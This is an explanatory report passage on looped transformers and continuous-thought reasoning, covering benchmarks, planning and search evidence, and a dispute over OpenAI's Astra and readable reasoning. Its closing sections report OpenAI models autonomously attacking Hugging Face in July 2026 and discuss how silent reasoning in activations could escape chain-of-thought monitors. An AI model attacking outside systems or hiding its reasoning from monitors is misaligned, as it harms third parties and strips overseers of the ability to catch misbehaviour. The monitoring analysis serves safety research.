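Zhu and colleagues trained their model on the prediction after every loop, whereas Huginn was trained only on the prediction after the last. A gate estimates the probability of stopping after each loop, much as in PonderNet. With no other constraint, the gate would gradually come to always use the last loop, because loops with a higher stopping probability receive more training and so improve further. To prevent this, they added a term to the loss that keeps the probabilities spread out. They then trained the gate separately to continue only if another loop would noticeably improve the prediction.

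The gate does not necessarily save computation. According to the survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), Ouro's released software runs every loop and uses the gate only to select which prediction to return.

### How much each loop adds

Researchers can change the number of loops after training, so they can test one set of weights at several depths. The table shows Huginn's scores on two multiple-choice tests and its speed on a single graphics card. In HellaSwag, the model picks how an everyday scene continues, and MMLU covers school and professional subjects. Guessing would score 25% on either.

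| Loops | Layers of computation | HellaSwag | MMLU | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 58.5% | 24.9% | 726 |
| 16 | 68 | 64.7% | 29.2% | 380 |
| 32 | 132 | 65.2% | 31.4% | 201 |

The HellaSwag scores and speeds come from Le and colleagues. Geiping and colleagues' own table has lower HellaSwag scores at 8 and 16 loops, apparently because those rows use a different scoring rule. The second doubling of loops added only half a point on HellaSwag and nearly halved the speed.

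The point at which loops stop helping also depends on the prompt. On a set of difficult science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The additional loops seem to help the model use the information in the prompt.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Huginn solved 34.8% with 32 loops and none with one. That contrast exaggerates the value of looping, because Huginn rarely ran just one loop during training, so its last two layers were seldom trained on such an early state. Geiping and colleagues also trained a comparison model that went through the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, it solved 1.8% of the problems and the looped model solved 9.0%. The two models had the same number of trainable weights and the same training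 data, but the looped model did many times more computation.

### Equal weights or equal computation

A looped model needs fewer weights, but every loop adds computation. *LoopMTP* (2026) puts the computation at about 2.5 times that of an ordinary model of the same size for three loops, and 7 times for nine, both in training and in use. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's 1.4-billion-weight model matches ordinary models with 4 billion weights on most benchmarks. But Ouro passes through its weights four times, which takes more computation than one pass through 4 billion weights. *Closing the Loop* (2026) calculates that training this way takes 1.4 times as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 3.9 billion weights.

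In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), from the University of Hong Kong and Yale, measured what the loops are worth. They did nearly 600 training runs with up to 16 loops and fitted a formula for the number of distinct copies of a block that would do as well as looping it. If training traces the effect of the weights through all T loops, that number is approximately

g = e^(1.11 × (1 − T^(−1.26)))

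| Loops | Equivalent number of distinct copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 2.80 |
| 16 | 2.94 |

A second loop is worth nearly as much as a second set of layers, but under this formula no number of loops is worth much more than three sets. Huginn's shortcut of training through only the last few loops lowers the value further. With four loops, training through only the last two reduces the value from 2.50 sets to 2.05 under the full formula.

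If the designer can choose the model's size, the formula predicts that not looping works best for a given amount of training computation, but two loops do almost as well. A model with 344 million weights and two loops predicted text slightly better than an ordinary model with 471 million weights, though it used 8% more computation.

Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), at Meta and MIT, found a similar pattern in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, which tested models with up to a billion weights and up to 32 loops. The first few loops helped, but further loops helped less and eventually made results worse, and some runs became unstable. Adjusting the weights slightly for each loop improved the results, but an ordinary model with twice as many layers still did better with similar training compute.

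Looping did use training computation more efficiently in models trained on a lot of text for their size. Ekbote and colleagues compared ordinary models trained on 160 tokens per weight with two-loop models trained on 80. The looped models predicted text just as accurately with less training computation. For a small model with plenty of data, a second pass through the looped layers can therefore help more than additional text.

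These studies mainly measured how well models predict text, and the results for reasoning can differ. Le and colleagues cite a comparison from *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) between a model that runs 12 layers twice and one with 24 distinct layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better), but it scored 34.3% on mathematics problems against 29.3%. Other looped models did not consistently share this advantage. Eight layers run three times scored 0.9 points below the 24-layer model, six layers run four times scored 0.5 above it, and four layers run six times scored 4.5 below it.

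Zhu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of factual knowledge per weight, but looped models were much better at combining facts. Predicting general text requires many facts, whereas a mathematics problem may require only a few facts and several steps.

When adding a looped module improves a language model, some of the gain can come from the extra weights. *RecurTrace* (2026) reports that adding a looped module with its own memory raised a model's accuracy by 1.2 points, while a control with similar extra capacity but no looping gained about half as much.

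Looping can also add computation without adding much delay. On an iPhone, a 30-layer model took 15.6 milliseconds per run and one that ran each layer twice in a row took 16.0, while a model with 60 distinct layers took 29.0. The phone presumably spends most of its time loading weights, and the looped model has to load each layer's weights only once to use them twice. Another way to save time is to repeat layers only for selected tokens. Le and colleagues describe a model that does this, Mixture-of-Recursions, which scored 0.6 points higher than an ordinary model with about three-quarters as much computation per pass. It also handled memory differently, so looping may not explain the whole gain.

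### Feeding a vector back in place of a word

When a model reasons in writing, each pass ends with a list of activations h, from which the model picks a token. The next pass begins with the embedding of that token, E[x], a fixed list of numbers that stands for it. Coconut, a method introduced in 2024, skips the choice of a token:

written reasoning: hₜ → token xₜ₊₁ → next input E[xₜ₊₁]

Coconut: hₜ → next input hₜ

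Each vector that the model feeds back is called a continuous thought. Every thought adds a full pass through the layers, so six thoughts in a 12-layer model add 72 layers to the longest chain of computation. The model keeps each thought's keys and values, as it does for written tokens, so later positions can attend to them.

*MIRAGE* (2026) describes how Coconut learns to do this. Training starts with ordinary written solutions, divided into steps. The first stage replaces the first step with a thought, the next stage replaces the first two steps with two thoughts, and so on until only the answer remains in text. Training scores only the text that follows the thoughts, so it never specifies what a thought should contain.

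This procedure requires worked solutions, which looped models such as Huginn can be trained without. It also slows training. An ordinary model can process every token of a training text at once because the whole text is available from the start, but Coconut has to compute its second thought before its third because each thought is the input to the next.

Work in 2026 has applied vector feedback to ordinary text, without worked solutions. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studied a model that passes its final activations from each token to the next. They then added a thought after every token. With one thought, the model computes

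aₜ = F(E[xₜ], bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = F(aₜ, aₜ)

F is the whole stack of layers, which can also attend to earlier positions. The first line combines the new token with the vector from the previous token. The second line runs the layers again, with the result of the first line as both inputs. The model uses the refined vector bₜ to predict the next token, and again as an input when it processes that token.

Huang and colleagues train the model by processing the whole text in parallel over several rounds, so they don't have to wait for each vector in turn. Each round uses the previous round's vectors, shifted by one position. This takes two rounds on average, and the thoughts also double the length of the sequence.

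The table compares models that execute 32 layers per token and were trained with the same amount of computation. The figures are in bits per byte, a measure of error in predicting text, so lower is better.

| Model | Smallest training budget | Largest training budget |
|---|---|---|
| 32 distinct layers | 0.769 | 0.717 |
| 16 layers, looped twice | 0.777 | 0.729 |
| 16 layers, one thought per token, with a vector passed to the next token | 0.783 | 0.718 |
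| 16 layers, one thought per token, without that link (PonderLM-2) | 0.797 | 0.733 |

At the largest budget, the model that passes vectors forward almost matched the one with 32 distinct layers while using about 46% fewer weights and half as much text. A model with 32 distinct layers and the same feedback did better than both, at about 0.712.

The link from one token to the next reduces error in its own right. Removing it raised the error of a 16-layer model from 0.783 to 0.792. In a 20-layer model without any thoughts, adding feedback lowered the error from 0.788 to 0.762, while doubling the number of layers lowered it to 0.767. Feedback made the model only about 10% slower to run. The comparison uses equal amounts of text, but feedback needs more computation per token of text during training.

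Using more thoughts at test time than in training did not help. A model trained with zero, one or two thoughts per token scored 0.789 with none, 0.778 with one and 0.776 with two (lower is better), but worsened to 0.782 with three and 0.787 with four.

Other groups are exploring similar connections. ByteDance's *Recycler* (2026) combines each token with the previous token's final activations and reportedly outperforms models with two to three times as many weights, especially in mathematics. *Latent Lattice Language Models* (Duggal, Wu and colleagues at MIT and Adobe, 2026) gives every layer its own vector that persists from token to token. With 406 million weights, the model reached a perplexity of 14.40, compared with 15.41 for an ordinary model of the same size.

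### Do the loops plan?

Huginn's scores support the third claim, that more computation at test time improves a network's choice, at least until the gains level off. They do not show that Huginn represents later words or steps, or computes over them.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for such steps in Huginn while it did arithmetic without writing out its work. One method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to activations from partway through the computation to see which token scores highest. Another, the coda lens, first passes them through Huginn's last two layers. If the model solved a problem one step per loop, intermediate results should become readable in order before the answer. The study found little evidence of this, and additional loops did not rival written reasoning on GSM8K. It did not rule out that Huginn computes intermediate results in a form its output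 layers cannot decode.

Other looped models do seem to carry out steps in sequence. Le and colleagues describe one trained with eight loops on problems of up to 12 steps. When it ran for more loops, it solved some problems that needed more steps than any in its training. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) reports experiments that spliced activations from altered problems into a looped model, and interprets the model's state as a single program running forward. A network that can work out what follows from a given start has part of what planning requires. But planning in Bush and colleagues' sense also means using predicted consequences to evaluate possible actions.

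Stronger evidence would come from interventions on a looped model like those on the Sokoban network's routes and on rhymes in ordinary language models.

### Several branches in one vector

When a model reasons in writing, it commits to one token at each step. The Coconut paper suggests that a continuous thought, which is a vector, can represent several possible next steps at once. Successive thoughts could then perform a breadth-first search, which examines everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on.

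Suppose point A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. The question is whether A can reach E or F. A model that reasons in writing might try B, arrive at D and have to go back. A model that reasons in vectors could instead compute

z₁ = (b + c) / √2

z₂ = (d + e) / √2

where each small letter is the vector for that point. If these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, z₂ has an overlap (dot product) of 0.71 with e and 0 with f. The model can answer "E" after two thoughts without having chosen a route.

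*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* summarises a 2025 proof that continuous thoughts can encode several search frontiers in this way for problems of reaching one point in a graph from another. The capacity is limited, though. A sum of k points overlaps with each point by about 1/√k, or 0.1 for 100 points. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04, so 100 points would still stand out, but 1,000 points, with an overlap of about 0.03 each, would not.

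Graph problems are also unusually favourable, because the model only has to represent which points it can reach. In Sokoban, a branch is a combination of box positions. Suppose one branch has box 1 on square 3 and box 2 on square 8, while another has box 1 on square 5 and box 2 on square 9. A vector that adds these positions together also fits a board with box 1 on square 3 and box 2 on square 9, which belongs to neither branch. The network could avoid this by using a different direction for each complete arrangement, but a small level has millions of arrangements.

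The main experimental evidence comes from ProsQA, a set of artificial questions about paths through a graph. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) recounts that Coconut's designers used the logit lens to read intermediate points from the model's thoughts and concluded that it was doing a breadth-first search. But an ordinary language model also gives several next words a substantial probability when it is undecided. To show that a model searches, researchers would have to find that a later thought contains the successors of several earlier candidates, and that removing one candidate removes only that candidate's successors.

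Later studies give reasons to doubt the search hypothesis. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) found that Coconut's reasoning pattern collapsed when the trained model ran, and had to correct this before testing the hypothesis. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites two further results. In Soft Thinking, which feeds the model a weighted mixture of word embeddings, such as 60% "left" and 40% "right", the model's later predictions mostly followed the most likely word, as if it had written only that word. Coconut and a successor, CODI, gained nothing from training on additional valid solutions to the same questions, although one might expect a model that can hold several routes in one vector to benefit from seeing several.

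Vectors can affect a model's answer without containing a search. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) reports that a model's latent step performs problem-specific computation that affects the answer, but that this computation is concentrated in a single transition at the start. A breadth-first search would need to extend its frontier repeatedly. Training with continuous thoughts may also mainly improve the weights, an explanation that *The Weight of Silence* (2026) favours for a model that plays chess. The theory shows that a vector can support a parallel search on certain graphs, but the evidence that trained language models do this is weak.

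### OpenAI's Astra

Looping became a public controversy on September 1, 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development said the technique was recurrent depth. Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning in a model's activations that people cannot reliably read (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

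OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He said OpenAI would publish more about the architecture later, but did not specify how many distinct layers Astra has, which layers it repeats or how often.

Depth here means how much sequential computation a model can do before it has to write a token. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could have a depth of up to 200, perhaps by running 100 layers twice or 50 layers four times. With at most 200 layers between written tokens, it would still have to write down most of a long argument.

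The limit also bears on which kind of recurrence Astra could use. The chain of computation that bypasses written tokens has a fixed maximum length in a model that loops its layers before each token, but it grows with the text in a model that passes vectors from token to token. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a design in which every token would add 48 layers to this chain, although its benefits "remain to be established". If Pachocki was counting the longest such chain, his statement means that Astra can't pass vectors from token to token without limit.

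### The dispute over readable reasoning

Companies monitor their models' written reasoning to catch deception and unauthorised actions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the report, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

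Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, explains the concern with an incident from July 2026, when several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face and investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what had happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that moving away from written reasoning would be "the wrong direction". Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and extending looping until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

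OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, and that The Information had caused undue alarm. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring written reasoning. *Astra* (Reece, 2026) quotes him adding that such monitoring is fragile and getting weaker, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026), an AI researcher and author, also rejects looping as the explanation for Astra's shorter written reasoning. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less text. OpenAI's system card, its report on the model's tests, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but Raschka finds no evidence that looping was responsible.

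The absence of such evidence does not show that looping is harmless either. The best test would compare two models with similar training and abilities, one looped and one not, and measure how often a monitor catches misbehaviour in each. Pachocki's figure does not measure this. It gives an upper limit on how much reasoning Astra can do silently between tokens, but does not show which parts of its reasoning Astra writes down.

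His figure also does not resolve the worry about precedent, since other developers need not accept the same limit. Research on smaller models suggests that developers have only a modest incentive to use many loops, because the gains shrink quickly after the second. Passing vectors between tokens may be more tempting, because it improved predictions with little loss of speed in Huang and colleagues' experiments and would allow much longer chains of silent reasoning. Whether these results hold for models as large as Astra is unknown.

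How much oversight would suffer depends partly on what people can read from activations. The logit lens can show which word a looped model would predict if it stopped early, and it should work best on models like Ouro, which are trained to make a usable prediction after every loop. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's intermediate predictions agree with its final answers better than written reasoning does, and they regard this as a sign of faithfulness. But these predictions reveal little about why the model produces one answer rather than another.

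Interventions can show that a vector affects the answer, as in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, but a researcher has to design each one to test a particular hypothesis. Tools that translate activations into English, such as the one Anthropic tested on Claude's rhymes, are closer to what a monitor needs, though their descriptions often contain false details. Written reasoning is also incomplete and may not reflect what determined the answer, but a monitor can search millions of pages of it for signs of problems nobody had thought to look for.
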